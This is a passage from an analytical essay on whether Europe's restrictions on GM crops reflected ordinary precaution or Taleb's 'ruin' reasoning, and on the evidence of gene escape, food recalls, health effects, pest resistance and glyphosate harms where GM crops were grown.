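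Public trust in official assurances about food was already low when the first shipments of American GM soybeans reached Europe in 1996. In March of that year, after years of reassurance, the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE. *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026), published on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, names the lingering trauma of the 1990s food crises as one possible source of Europe's strictness. Distrust of official assurances is a reason for caution that doesn't depend on fear of ruin.

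### What the Commission meant by precaution

The European Commission set out its own version of the principle in February 2000, in its Communication on the precautionary principle. Officials may invoke it once they have identified a potentially dangerous effect and a scientific evaluation cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty. Any measure they then take should be:

- proportional to the level of protection they have chosen
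- free of discrimination between similar cases
- consistent with measures they have already taken
- based on an examination of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting
- open to review when new scientific data arrive
- clear about who must produce the missing evidence

The Commission also said that measures must not aim at zero risk, which rarely exists. This is nearly the opposite of ruin-based precaution, even though the Commission put health before economic considerations and accepted that a total ban may sometimes be the only possible response.

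The EU has regulated the release of GM organisms under Directive 2001/18 since adopting it in March 2001. The directive comes closest to the language of ruin in its fourth recital, one of the numbered paragraphs in which EU lawmakers explain their reasons. They warn that living organisms may reproduce and cross national frontiers, and that the effects on the environment "may be irreversible". Spread and permanence are two elements of ruin, but the recital refers to frontiers between member states and does not mention harm to the world as a whole.

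The rest of the directive sets up a licensing system. A company submits an environmental risk assessment for its specific GM plant, covering risks such as toxicity, allergies, effects on other species and marker genes making an antibiotic less useful. If the authorities approve the plant, their consent lasts at most ten years, and the company must monitor and label the crop. Like the ruin rule, the assessment considers only risks, so a large benefit does not help an application. But companies can produce the required evidence, and the EU has approved dozens of GM products for import based on it.

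However, the EU approved only one more crop for cultivation after 1998, the Amflora potato, in 2010. The EU's General Court annulled that approval in 2013 because the Commission had broken procedural rules.

### What the WTO panel decided

The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the moratorium at the World Trade Organization in 2003. The WTO's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures lets a government restrict trade to protect people, animals or plants, but normally only if a risk assessment supports the restriction. If there is too little evidence for an assessment, the government may restrict trade provisionally while it looks for more.

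The panel's September 2006 report on the case, *EC – Biotech Products*, largely found against Europe. The panel held that a general moratorium had been in force from June 1999 until at least August 2003 and had caused "undue delay", and it found such delay for 24 of the 27 individual products it examined. It also ruled against nine bans that six member states had placed on products the EU had already approved. It found that no adequate risk assessment supported these bans, and that the six governments could not justify them by citing insufficient evidence, because the EU's own scientific committees had been able to assess the products.

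People on both sides have read more into the case than the panel decided. The panel objected to a government neither approving nor refusing GM products, and to bans that were not based on an assessment. It did not decide whether GM products are safe, whether they are equivalent to conventional ones, or whether a government may require approval before sale. It also declined to say whether the precautionary principle is a binding rule of general international law.

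Europe's lawyers argued that no moratorium existed and attributed the delays to requests for more data and the rewriting of the law. Legal tactics partly explain this defence, but a government that had deliberately stopped a technology to prevent global ruin would probably have defended itself differently.

### The grounds for national bans

Several governments banned MON810, the Bt maize, within their own borders, including France in 2008 and Germany in 2009. The German agriculture minister, Ilse Aigner, said she had good reason to believe the maize was a danger to the environment, and her officials relied on laboratory studies of ladybird larvae and water fleas. Hungary went further. Its constitution, in force since 2012, includes farming free of GM organisms as part of the right to physical and mental health. A constitutional rule has no expiry date and doesn't require anyone to weigh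 benefits, so in form it is closer to the ruin rule than anything in EU law is, but its stated ground is health.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, limited such bans. In 2011, in a case about the French ban, it held that an emergency measure requires a clear and serious risk. In 2017 it ruled on the case of Giorgio Fidenato, an Italian farmer prosecuted for planting MON810. It held that a member state may not take emergency measures against an approved GM crop based on the precautionary principle alone, but needs evidence of a likely serious risk. A ban based on a small, unproven chance of catastrophe would fail this test.

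The EU gave governments another way to ban the crops in Directive 2015/412, which the Commission had first proposed in 2010. A member state may now prohibit cultivation of an approved crop on grounds such as:

- environmental policy
- town and country planning
- land use
- socio-economic effects
- keeping GM material out of other products
- agricultural policy
- public policy, though never as the only ground

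Under this law, a ban must be proportionate, and its grounds may not conflict with the EU's environmental risk assessment, which makes a ban based on fear of ruin practically impossible. If the EU's scientists have found a crop safe for the environment, a minister may still cite its effects on the landscape or on local organic farmers.

The directive also lets a government ask the company, through the Commission, to exclude its territory from the approval, and the government need not give a reason. Most of the nineteen member states in which MON810 is barred took this route in 2015, and the company did not object. Their official requests therefore provide little evidence of their motives, and some ministers may privately have feared ruin. But a national ban does little to prevent global ruin, since Spain and Brazil still plant genetically modified crops.

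### The 2018 ruling on gene editing

Directive 2001/18 exempts plants produced by older forms of mutation breeding from the full GM procedure. In 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that this exemption did not cover newer methods of mutagenesis, such as gene editing, because lawmakers had meant to exempt only methods with a long safety record. The Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, had brought the case with other groups over herbicide-tolerant varieties.

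This judgment comes closer to the ruin argument than any other official text. The judges reasoned that the newer methods might carry risks similar to those of transgenesis, and that breeders could use them to produce modified varieties much faster and in much larger quantities than before. Taleb and colleagues make the same complaint about the speed of genetic engineering. The judges also cited the recital about irreversible effects.

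But they drew a much milder conclusion. The plants needed authorisation, but nobody had to prove with near-certainty that they were harmless. The exemption for older mutation breeding also depends on its record of several decades without disaster, and Taleb and colleagues reject that kind of record as proof that GM crops are safe.

### The 2026 regulation

The EU has since passed a law, Regulation 2026/1388, that will reverse the effect of that ruling for many gene-edited plants. The European Parliament adopted it on 17 June 2026, and the EU published it in its Official Journal on 26 June, according to the *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) from Defra, the British environment ministry. It entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, the old GM rules cover these plants, according to the European Commission's page about the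 law.

The regulation covers plants made by targeted mutagenesis, which changes a plant's DNA at a chosen place, or by cisgenesis, which inserts genetic material that breeders could already have obtained by crossing. It divides plants made with these new genomic techniques (NGTs) into two categories. European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) summarises the duties for each category, and the table compares them with those for transgenic crops.

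| | NGT-1 | NGT-2 | Transgenic crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Limited changes that could also arise in nature or through conventional breeding | All other NGT plants | Plants with genes from species they cannot cross with |
| Before sale | Authorities check that the plant belongs in the category | Risk assessment and authorisation | Risk assessment and authorisation |
| Labelling | Seed only | Full labelling and tracing | Full labelling and tracing |
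| National cultivation bans under GM law | No | Yes | Yes |
| Use in organic farming | No | No | No |

Whether a plant counts as NGT-1 depends mainly on the size and number of its genetic changes. According to Verfassungsblog, developers may insert or substitute up to 20 base pairs, the letters of DNA, at no more than three sites in a protein-coding gene. They may delete a stretch of any length.

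Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide, the two traits that dominate GM farming, fall into NGT-2 however small the edit. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which contains the text negotiators agreed in December 2025, gives the reasons. Careless use of herbicide-tolerant plants can produce resistant weeds or lead farmers to spray more, "regardless of the breeding technique", and insecticidal plants may harm pollinators. These are ordinary ecological concerns, and the one about weeds would apply equally to herbicide-tolerant plants from conventional breeding, which the ruin argument treats as acceptable.

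The same text keeps national bans for NGT-2 because cultivation has "strong national, regional and local dimensions". It mentions the precautionary principle by name when it requires companies to monitor the environmental effects of NGT-2 plants, though authorities may waive that requirement in some cases.

Transgenic crops, which are nearly all the GM crops that farmers grow today, gain nothing from the reform. Recital 10 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulamentul (UE) 2026/1388* (2026), the Romanian version of the final law, keeps them under the existing legislation because the inserted gene might pose specific risks and because lawmakers saw no sign that the requirements needed changing. Bt maize and Golden Rice therefore face the same rules as before. Genetic Literacy Project's *Europe’s small step to unwind its science-free precautionism of crop biotech* (2026) praises the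 law as a break with Europe's "precautionary reflex" but criticizes it for not treating engineered crops as normal.

In this partial reversal, EU lawmakers have relaxed the rules only for plants outside the transgenic class that Taleb and his co-authors single out, which also weakens any claim that Europe has tried their 2014 argument and abandoned it. A supporter of the ruin argument could accept much of the new regulation. But the EU assesses transgenic crops one by one and approves many for import, so its stricter rules for them don't prove that it fears ruin.

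### The new court cases

Six governments voted against the regulation in the Council of the EU: Croatia, Hungary, Austria, Romania, Slovenia and Slovakia. Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained. Greenpeace, beekeepers, hunters, bakers and members of the Slovak Academy of Sciences backed an appeal against it. On 2 September 2026 the Slovak prime minister, Robert Fico, announced that his government would sue. He argued that there was no evidence that the plants were harmless, and TASR's *PM Fico* quotes him as saying "we don't know what it could do to people".

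Deutschlandfunk's *Gentechnikverordnung der EU* (2026) confirms that a group of German companies and farm associations filed a separate action on 21 September. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* lists the Slovak case as C-1034/26 at the Court of Justice, and the action by Dottenfelder Bio-Saat, a German organic breeding association, and others as T-622/26 at the General Court. Filing a case does not suspend an EU law, and the judges must still decide whether the German action is admissible.

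Fico's complaint is about uncertain health effects. SAFE (2026), a consumer group that supports the Slovak case, stresses labelling and the 2018 ruling that gene-edited plants are GM organisms. The organic farmers of BIO AUSTRIA (2026) do invoke the precautionary principle, but also freedom of choice, and want no release of the plants until the Court has ruled. On the day of the vote, the environmental group GLOBAL 2000 warned in *Gentechnik* (2026) of "great risks" to the environment and farming, but gave most of its attention to labels, patents and the market power of seed companies. During the negotiations, Parliament had also wanted to ban patents on these plants because they would give multinationals more power over farmers' access to seed, according to a comparison of drafts from the Council of the EU, but the final law allows such patents.

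Gerd Winter, the lawyer behind the German action, uses language similar to Taleb's. In taz's *Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen*, he predicts that pollen from NGT-1 plants will cause "systemic contamination" of other crops and wild plants. He also objects to counting base pairs, because a small change in DNA can have a large effect on the plant. The spread he describes is systemic in the sense of the ruin argument. But apart from damage to wild plants, the losses he expects are broken contracts and withdrawn certificates for farms that sell GM-free food.

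### Who did speak of catastrophe?

Some prominent opponents did use the language of ruin. In 2008 Prince Charles, now King Charles III, told the *Daily Telegraph* that reliance on genetic engineering was guaranteed to cause the biggest environmental disaster of all time. A decade earlier Peter Melchett, then director of Greenpeace UK, told a House of Lords inquiry that his organisation's opposition to releasing GM organisms was permanent, because major uncertainties would always remain. No amount of testing could answer his objection, and the same is true of the 2014 argument. Greenpeace campaigned across Europe during the moratorium, and its South-East Asian branch later petitioned the Philippine courts against Golden Rice.

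Neither man had a vote on GM approvals. The ministers who did talked about labels, harm to ladybirds and missing data. But they answered to voters who had heard the campaigners, so public fear of catastrophe could have led to restrictions whose texts never mention it. It is hard to tell how much this fear contributed, because the same voters also had BSE in mind, disliked American seed companies and saw little benefit for themselves in maize that resists caterpillars. The German coalition's statement, in GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, attributes the near-absence of GM crops from European fields to opposition from consumers and the market.

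### Weighing the two readings

The strongest evidence that Europe's restrictions were ordinary precaution mixed with politics is that Europe imported GM soya. In 2015 the Commission estimated that EU livestock needed more than 36 million tonnes of soya a year, while EU farmers grew only 1.4 million. Most of the rest came from countries where about nine-tenths of the soya crop was GM. Beans imported for feed rarely grow into plants, so a government that worries about European wildlife can sensibly import GM soya that it won't let farmers sow. This makes no sense for a government that fears global ruin, because a field in Brazil is part of the same biosphere and European demand helps to keep it planted.

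Critics have a better case about how governments acted after the scientists had reported. A company applied in 2001 to grow a Bt maize called 1507, and the European Food Safety Authority repeatedly judged it safe. When governments voted in February 2014, nineteen of the twenty-eight opposed it and five were in favour. Verfassungsblog argues that the EU stretched the precautionary principle so far that it undervalued new information, idealised full certainty and ignored forgone benefits. That fairly describes how ruin-based precaution would look in practice, and such conduct breaks the Commission's own 2000 guidance on costs and review.

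The 2026 reform only partly answers this criticism. According to the same commentary, European consumer groups told the Commission in 1992 that a quicker procedure could follow once regulators had gained experience. Regulators have gained most of that experience with transgenic crops, yet lawmakers relaxed the rules for gene-edited ones. A system that truly adjusted to evidence would at least have reconsidered the rules for Bt maize.

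Still, governments can ignore evidence without fearing ruin. A minister loses very little by blocking a crop that voters dislike and few local farmers want, whatever scientists report. The official texts, the feed imports and the Spanish maize fields all fit that explanation better than a fear of global catastrophe. Most of the harm from the restrictions therefore came from ordinary precaution as European governments practised it. Ruin reasoning is partly responsible only to the extent that campaigners' warnings of catastrophe turned the public against the crops.

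## Did the predicted harms appear where GM crops were grown?

Most of the evidence on the ruin argument's predictions comes from the Americas, where farmers grow most of the world's GM crops. A harm supports the argument only if conventional crops would have caused less of it, and only a harm that keeps spreading would be a sign of the ruin that Taleb and colleagues fear.

### Genes that escaped

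The clearest escape involved a grass for golf courses. In 2002 Scotts, a lawn-care company working with Monsanto, planted about 160 hectares of glyphosate-tolerant creeping bentgrass in central Oregon. The plant lives for years, has tiny seeds and wind-borne pollen, and crosses with wild relatives nearby, so it was far more likely to escape than maize or soybeans. Scientists at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) placed test plants around the fields and found that pollen had carried the gene as far as 21 kilometres. Scotts removed the fields in 2003 and tried to kill the plants that had spread beyond them. Three years later María Zapiola and colleagues at Oregon State University tested bentgrass growing wild in the district and found that 62 per cent of the plants tolerated glyphosate. More tolerant plants turned up later in eastern Oregon and Idaho.

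The prediction that once a GM plant escapes, nobody can get it back came true for creeping bentgrass. Regulators may also have underestimated how far its genes could travel. According to *Pollen-mediated gene flow from transgenic perennial creeping bentgrass and hybridization*, researchers usually study gene flow in greenhouses or on plots too small to show the full distance. The US Department of Agriculture fined Scotts $500,000 but lifted its controls on the grass in 2017, and Scotts agreed not to sell it. The harm falls mainly on people who maintain irrigation canals, because glyphosate no longer clears the grass from the banks.

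An experiment in *Annual Glyphosate Treatments Alter Growth of Unaffected Bentgrass (Agrostis) Weeds* suggests why the damage stayed small. The researchers mimicked glyphosate tolerance in ordinary bentgrass, partly because transgenic plants might have escaped from their plots too. Where they sprayed glyphosate, the protected plants grew more shoots and flowers, most likely because the spray had weakened their neighbours. The gene therefore helps the grass mainly where people keep spraying glyphosate, and land managers can remove most of that advantage by switching to another weedkiller.

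Canola escapes more often than bentgrass because its small seeds fall from lorries and sprout on the verge. In 2010 Meredith Schafer and colleagues surveyed about 5,400 kilometres of road in North Dakota and found canola at 45 per cent of their stops. Roughly four-fifths of the plants they tested carried a gene for herbicide tolerance. Two plants tolerated both glyphosate and glufosinate. No company sold canola with that combination, so GM plants had evidently crossed with each other outside anybody's control. In Quebec, Suzanne Warwick and colleagues followed a weedy relative that had picked up glyphosate tolerance from canola. The number of hybrids fell sharply within a few years, but the gene was still present after six, even though nobody was spraying the site. Organic farmers in western Canada lost the most, and many gave up canola because they could not keep GM plants out of it.

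Mexico was a more sensitive case, because people first domesticated maize there and its farmers still grow many local varieties, called landraces. The government stopped approving GM maize plantings in 1998, but Mexico kept importing American grain for food and feed, and some farmers probably sowed it. In 2001 David Quist and Ignacio Chapela of the University of California, Berkeley, reported in *Nature* that landraces in the state of Oaxaca contained transgenic DNA, and that this DNA had broken up and scattered through the maize genome. Other biologists replied that the method used to detect the scattering easily gives false results, and in April 2002 the journal's editor wrote that the evidence did not justify publishing the paper.

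Later surveys gave conflicting results about how common the genes were. Sol Ortiz-García and colleagues tested more than 150,000 seeds from 125 fields in Oaxaca in 2003 and 2004 and found no transgenes. Alma Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues found some in samples from 2001 and 2004 at a few places in the same region. George Dyer and colleagues detected proteins from GM crops in about 3 per cent of their seed samples from a larger part of Mexico. Quist and Chapela were therefore probably right that transgenes had entered the landraces but wrong about what happened to them afterwards. The genes were rare and patchy, and nobody has shown that a landrace grew worse or disappeared because of them.

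The best evidence of an ecological effect comes from wild cotton in Mexico. In 2011 Ana Wegier and colleagues reported proteins from GM cotton in about a quarter of the wild seeds they tested, including some from a plant roughly 750 kilometres from the nearest GM cotton field. In 2021 Valeria Vázquez-Barrios and colleagues published a study of one wild population in Yucatán. Cotton plants secrete nectar from their leaves to attract ants, which drive off plant-eating insects. Wild plants with the glyphosate-tolerance gene made less of this nectar, attracted different ants and suffered more insect damage, while plants with a Bt gene made nectar all the time. Taleb and colleagues say engineers cannot foresee unintended effects of this kind on wild species and their insects. But a gene that leaves a plant worse defended should tend to become rarer rather than spread out of control.

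*Environmental Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Noack, Engist and colleagues, 2024), a review of this literature in *Science*, acknowledges considerable evidence that genes move from GM crops into wild plants, and that the fate of such hybrids is hard to predict. It concludes that the risk of environmental or economic damage appears to be low so far. The prediction of uncontrolled spread was therefore right that the genes would persist, but none of them has gone on to spread through many species or done great harm where it became established.

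### Recalls from the food supply

Unapproved GM crops got into food on two occasions. StarLink was a Bt maize from Aventis. The EPA allowed it only for animal feed and industrial use, because its protein broke down slowly in digestion tests and might cause allergies. Farmers planted it on less than 1 per cent of the American maize area. In September 2000 campaigners announced they had found its DNA in taco shells, and food companies recalled about 300 products.

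The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention then investigated 28 people whose symptoms looked like an allergic reaction to maize. Tests found no antibodies to the StarLink protein in those who gave blood. The test was new and could have missed a reaction, so the result is reassuring but not conclusive. Aventis withdrew the maize and paid to buy back the harvest. Antoniou, a geneticist who is critical of GM crops, points out that testers still found StarLink maize in food ten years after the withdrawal.

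The other crop was LL601, a glufosinate-tolerant rice that Bayer had field-tested until 2001 but never sold. In 2006 traces of it appeared in American long-grain rice, about six grains in every 10,000. Investigators could not determine how it got there. Europe and Japan restricted imports of American rice, prices fell, and in 2011 Bayer agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million. Nobody reported an illness. The industry removed nearly all the LL601 within a couple of seasons by no longer planting the seed variety that contained it.

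These cases show how poorly companies kept their GM crops separate from others. They also contradict the claim that GM crops in general cannot be recalled. Maize and rice come back each year mostly because people sow them, so farmers can make a variety almost disappear by sowing something else. Bentgrass, however, persists without being sown. Whether a GM plant can be recalled therefore depends on the biology of the species, which a regulator can check before approving a trial.

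### Did people who ate GM food fall ill?

In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published the most thorough review of the health evidence, *Genetically Engineered Crops*, after examining more than 900 studies. The committee compared trends in cancer, diabetes, coeliac disease, food allergies, autism and other conditions in the United States and Canada with those in Britain and western Europe. People in the United States and Canada have eaten GM foods since the mid-1990s, while people in Britain and western Europe have eaten far less. The committee found no pattern of differences that GM food could explain, and no substantiated evidence that GM foods were less safe than conventional ones.

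That comparison comes close to the test the ruin argument implies, but it is coarse because North Americans and Europeans also differ in diet, medicine and much else. It would not reveal a rare illness, or one that takes forty years to develop. Representatives of 17 scientific societies and research organisations supported most of the committee's findings, according to *National Academies report has broad support*. Two advocates of GM crops, L. Val Giddings and Henry Miller, attacked the report. The committee replied in *Elevating the conversation about GE crops* that the pair had misrepresented the report and wanted an "authoritarian role for science".

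Livestock eat far more GM maize and soya than people do. Alison Van Eenennaam and Amy Young compared the health and growth of American farm animals before and after GM feed was introduced, in records covering more than 100 billion animals, and found no harmful trend. Most of those animals were chickens, which farmers slaughter at a few weeks old, so the records are weak evidence about diseases that develop slowly.

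The most famous evidence of harm came from a two-year rat study that Gilles-Éric Séralini of the University of Caen, in France, and his colleagues published in 2012. They divided 200 rats into twenty groups of ten. Nine groups of each sex ate NK603, a glyphosate-tolerant maize, or drank water containing the weedkiller Roundup, or ate maize sprayed with Roundup as it grew. Only one group of each sex served as a control. *Glyphosate, Roundup and the Failures of Regulatory Assessment*, which is sympathetic to the study, summarises the result as two to three times as many large tumours in treated females as in controls, and earlier deaths.

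Groups of ten rats were too small to support that conclusion. In the most striking comparison, seven of ten treated females died early, against two of ten controls. By a standard exact test, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about 7 per cent of the time, and eighteen such comparisons were possible. The rats were also of a strain that often develops tumours with age. The journal retracted the paper in November 2013 because the results were inconclusive, though it found no fraud. *Environmental Sciences Europe* republished it in 2014.

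The EU then funded G-TwYST, a larger test of the same maize. Its two-year cancer study, which Pablo Steinberg and colleagues reported in 2019, used 50 rats of each sex per group, as international guidelines recommend. The maize made up 11 or 33 per cent of the rats' feed. The researchers found no adverse effect of the maize, whether or not farmers had sprayed it with Roundup. An earlier EU project, GRACE, had fed rats MON810 maize for up to a year with the same outcome. Antoniou still maintains that NK603 is not equivalent to conventional maize, but a difference in composition would not by itself show harm.

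Even a good feeding study can miss small or rare harms. If a tumour normally affects 10 per cent of rats, researchers comparing groups of 50 would have a four-in-five chance of detecting an increase only if the rate rose to about a third. If a food injured one rat in a thousand, a group of 50 would have a 95 per cent chance of containing no injured rat, yet the same rate among 330 million Americans would mean 330,000 injured people. Researchers can't raise the dose as they would with a chemical, because a diet of nothing but maize makes rats ill anyway. Rats also don't reliably develop the allergies that people do. The negative results are therefore good evidence against the large effects that Séralini reported, but only weak evidence against small ones.

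Weedkiller residues on food were among the dangers Taleb and colleagues named, and scientists still disagree about whether glyphosate causes cancer. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as "probably carcinogenic". The agency asks whether a substance can cause cancer at all, whereas regulators ask whether it is likely to at realistic doses, and most regulators have answered no. FactCheck.org's *Politicians Say Glyphosate Weedkiller Causes Cancer But Evidence Not Clear-Cut* (2026) sets out the main studies:

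- The Agricultural Health Study, which has followed more than 54,000 licensed American pesticide users, found no association between glyphosate and any type of cancer.
- Luoping Zhang and colleagues combined several studies in 2019 and found a 41 per cent higher rate of non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, in the most exposed groups.
- A 2025 study found various cancers in rats at doses tied to European safety limits, but German government scientists said that earlier studies with much higher doses had not found this.

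The older literature on glyphosate is less trustworthy than it seemed, because in December 2025 a journal retracted an influential safety review from 2000 after an internal email suggested that Monsanto employees had ghostwritten it. Nearly all the human evidence of risk concerns people who spray glyphosate for a living, and they receive far larger doses than people who eat the crops. *Genetically Modified Plants in Agriculture*, a broad review, mentions a correlation between rising glyphosate use and rising rates of Alzheimer's disease in the United States. Two trends rising over the same decades are very weak evidence of causation, especially in an ageing population.

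### Insects and weeds that adapted

Taleb and colleagues expect harm to grow faster than the scale of its cause, and pest resistance is one way to test this. When a field of Bt maize kills nearly every caterpillar in it, the few survivors carry genes for resistance and breed with one another. Regulators therefore tell farmers to plant a refuge, a strip of ordinary maize where susceptible insects survive. Insects from the refuge mate with the rare resistant ones, and most of their offspring still die on the Bt plants, as long as resistance requires two copies of a gene.

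It has worked unevenly. Bruce Tabashnik, Jeffrey Fabrick and Yves Carrière examined 73 cases in 2023, each covering one pest, one country and one Bt protein. Resistance had made the crop noticeably less effective in 3 cases by 2005 and in 26 cases, involving 11 species, by 2020. In another 30 cases they found no loss of susceptibility. The area of Bt crops roughly quadrupled over those fifteen years, so the number of resistance cases grew faster than the area. But resistance takes time to evolve, and cases would have accumulated even if the area had stayed the same, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the increase was due to scale and how much to time.

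The damage is limited. When pests become resistant to a Bt protein, farmers go back to spraying or buy seed with another protein, which leaves them roughly where they would have been without the crop. Organic farmers lose more because they spray Bt bacteria themselves, though they did nothing to cause the resistance. Bt crops can also benefit farmers who don't grow them. Noack and colleagues cite a study of the American Midwest in which the European corn borer became scarcer across whole regions, including on farms that grew no Bt maize.

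Weeds have adapted to glyphosate in the same way. More than 48 species have evolved resistance to it since 1996, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Is glyphosate weedkiller a danger to humans, bees and the environment?*. The first known case was a ryegrass in Australia, where farmers were not yet growing glyphosate-tolerant crops, so heavy use of the weedkiller was enough to produce resistance. Most of these weeds did not get their tolerance from GM plants. *Genomic‐based epidemiology reveals independent origins and gene flow of glyphosate resistance* traces it in kochia, a North American tumbleweed, to extra copies of the plant's own gene for the protein that glyphosate attacks. The trait arose more than once, moved between kochia populations and spread widely. It may be permanent, but other weedkillers still kill most of these plants.

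### More weedkiller

Farmers responded to resistant weeds by spraying more herbicide and using other kinds. Worldwide glyphosate use increased about fifteenfold after glyphosate-tolerant crops arrived. Noack and colleagues report that herbicide-tolerant crops either left the total quantity of pesticides about the same or raised it substantially, while Bt crops reduced insecticide spraying. They note that in India alone, Bt cotton has prevented millions of cases of insecticide poisoning a year among small farmers.

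Quantity is a poor measure of harm because a kilogram of one weedkiller can be much more poisonous than a kilogram of another. One study weighted American pesticide use by toxicity and found that GM crops lowered the total at first, but it later rose again, partly because of resistance. Breakthrough Journal's *Mythbusting MAHA* is more favourable, claiming that the toxicity of herbicide use has stayed level or fallen for many crops. Many studies also ignore the additives that help glyphosate stick to leaves, some of which are more toxic than glyphosate itself.

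Seed companies also began to sell crops that tolerate dicamba, an older weedkiller that evaporates easily and drifts. In 2017 Kevin Bradley of the University of Missouri estimated that dicamba had injured about 1.5 million hectares of American soybeans that lacked the tolerance gene. Noack and colleagues cite evidence that such damage led neighbouring farmers to buy tolerant seed to protect their own crops. Of the documented harms, this comes closest to spreading in a self-reinforcing way, because each field of the tolerant crop gives nearby farmers a reason to plant it too. But the spread depends on farmers buying the seed, and a regulator can stop it by restricting when or whether they may spray dicamba.

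### Glyphosate and newborn babies

The most serious evidence of harm comes from economists who treated the arrival of GM crops as a natural experiment. In *Down the River*, Dias, Rocha and Soares (2020) studied Brazil from 2000 to 2010, when GM soybeans became legal and farmers' use of glyphosate tripled. They predicted where glyphosate use would rise by estimating how much each municipality stood to gain from the new seeds, given its soil and climate. Comparing places with high and low glyphosate use could have been misleading, because soybean booms also change incomes and health care. They then looked at births in other municipalities in the same river basin.

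Dias and colleagues compared births upstream and downstream of the expanding soybean areas because money from a soybean boom could reach neighbours on every side, but a chemical in a river can harm only those downstream. They found that birth outcomes worsened downstream and did not change upstream. The average increase in glyphosate use raised infant deaths by 0.88 per 1,000 births, or 5 per cent, which adds up to 503 deaths a year. Premature births and low birth weights also became more common.

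Several other results fit the explanation. The effect appeared only after the government authorised GM seed, and only where there was enough rain in the spraying season and the soil eroded easily. Three-quarters of the extra deaths came from respiratory conditions and conditions that arise around birth, which is what damage during pregnancy would cause. Mateus Dias, a co-author, told Dialogue Earth that they still found some effect up to a hundred kilometres from the fields.

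The study's weakness is that nobody measured how much glyphosate the mothers drank, so something else that washes off soybean fields could be the cause. Dias and colleagues argue against this because the GM seeds greatly reduced the use of other herbicides and the few available measurements showed no general rise in water pollution. This makes glyphosate the most likely cause but doesn't prove it. Another Brazilian study, described by Noack and colleagues, offers some support by linking increased pesticide use to childhood cancer.

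*Glyphosate exposure and GM seed rollout unequally reduced perinatal health* (Reynier and Rubin, 2025) compares rural US counties whose soil and climate suited GM maize, soybeans and cotton with counties where they did not, using data on more than 9 million births between 1990 and 2013. Birth weight and length of pregnancy followed similar trends in both groups until 1996, then worsened in the suitable counties, where glyphosate use was rising fastest. According to the University of Oregon, where the two economists did the research, average exposure reduced birth weight by 23 to 32 grams and shortened pregnancy by about one day. The effect was twelve times as large in the tenth of babies with the lowest expected weight as in the tenth with the highest.

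An average loss of 30 grams is about 1 per cent of a newborn's weight. It would not matter much to most babies, but it could matter to those who were going to be very small anyway. The causal claim assumes that nothing else happened specifically to maize, soybean and cotton counties in 1996 and 1997 that would have harmed babies. Rubin states this assumption in an interview published by Sadiq (2025), in *University of Oregon study finds link between widely used herbicide and infant*. He and Reynier controlled for income, employment and other pesticides, among other things.

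Other economists doubt the assumption. Ferraro, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Perhaps Still the Lesser Evil?*, reran the test with data on seed sales, which measure adoption more directly than soil and climate do. They also used a separate source of variation, the arrival of cheap generic glyphosate products. They found no consistent, significant effect across twelve measures of infant health. They also found that counties that adopted GM crops were probably changing in other ways too, so the harm Reynier and Rubin detected may have had another cause. The study is a conference paper, and its authors criticize the quality of the pesticide data.

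Measuring glyphosate in individual women would give better evidence than estimating their exposure from a county's crops. NYU Langone Health reports a study of 1,450 pregnant women in which those with more glyphosate in their urine in mid-pregnancy were more likely to go into labour early. But women with high levels may eat or live differently, and glyphosate also reaches people from conventional crops and gardens.

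The American effect is therefore in doubt. The evidence for the Brazilian effect is stronger, because the criticism by Ferraro and colleagues concerns trends in farming counties and would not easily explain why harm appeared only downstream. If the Brazilian estimate is right, GM soybeans contributed to several hundred infant deaths a year by allowing farmers to spray glyphosate over the growing crop. Regulators, who considered glyphosate safe at the time, would have missed a grave harm.

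Yet this harm is still different in kind from ruin. Glyphosate does not reproduce, and less spraying would mean less exposure. There is also no sign that the damage grows faster than exposure. Using Reynier and Rubin's figures, the campaign group U.S. Right to Know gives an average loss of 29.8 grams at mean exposure and 62 to 95 grams at three times the mean. Three times 29.8 is about 89, so the loss rises roughly in proportion to exposure. This is weak evidence, because a statistical model that fits a straight line would tend to show a proportional rise even if the true relationship were different.

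The net harm also depends on what farmers would have sprayed otherwise. In the interview Sadiq published, Rubin said glyphosate replaced chemicals that were probably at least as toxic, though farmers had used far less of them. Ordinary precaution, such as monitoring rivers and limiting spraying near them, would have been enough to deal with this risk without a ban on genetic engineering.

### Forests, birds and butterflies

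Noack and colleagues found that GM crops had both good and bad effects on wildlife. Deforestation in Brazil increased where GM crops raised productivity most, since farmers had more reason to clear land. Higher output may have spared forests elsewhere by lowering crop prices, but nobody has measured the net effect on forests worldwide. Across the United States, overall bird diversity rose with GM crops. Insect-eating birds increased, especially around GM cotton, while plant-eating birds declined, especially around GM soybeans.

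It is hard to tell how far GM crops are to blame for the decline of the monarch butterfly. Monarch caterpillars eat only milkweed, and glyphosate removed much of the milkweed from Midwestern fields. John Pleasants and Karen Oberhauser estimated that the region's milkweed fell by 58 per cent between 1999 and 2010. But Jack Boyle and colleagues examined museum specimens going back to 1900 and concluded that both monarchs and milkweed had been declining since about the 1950s, long before GM crops.

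Laboratory studies have found toxic effects of Bt proteins on butterflies and lacewings, among other species, but under realistic field conditions the direct risk appears small or absent for the species tested. Noack and colleagues warn that soil and water organisms have received little attention and that industry funded many of the studies. They also point out that researchers usually compare GM fields with conventional monocultures, which are already poor habitats. That comparison is a weak basis for calling GM crops good for nature, but it is the right one for assessing the ruin argument, which claims that engineering adds a new danger to monoculture.

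### Did staple crops become more fragile?

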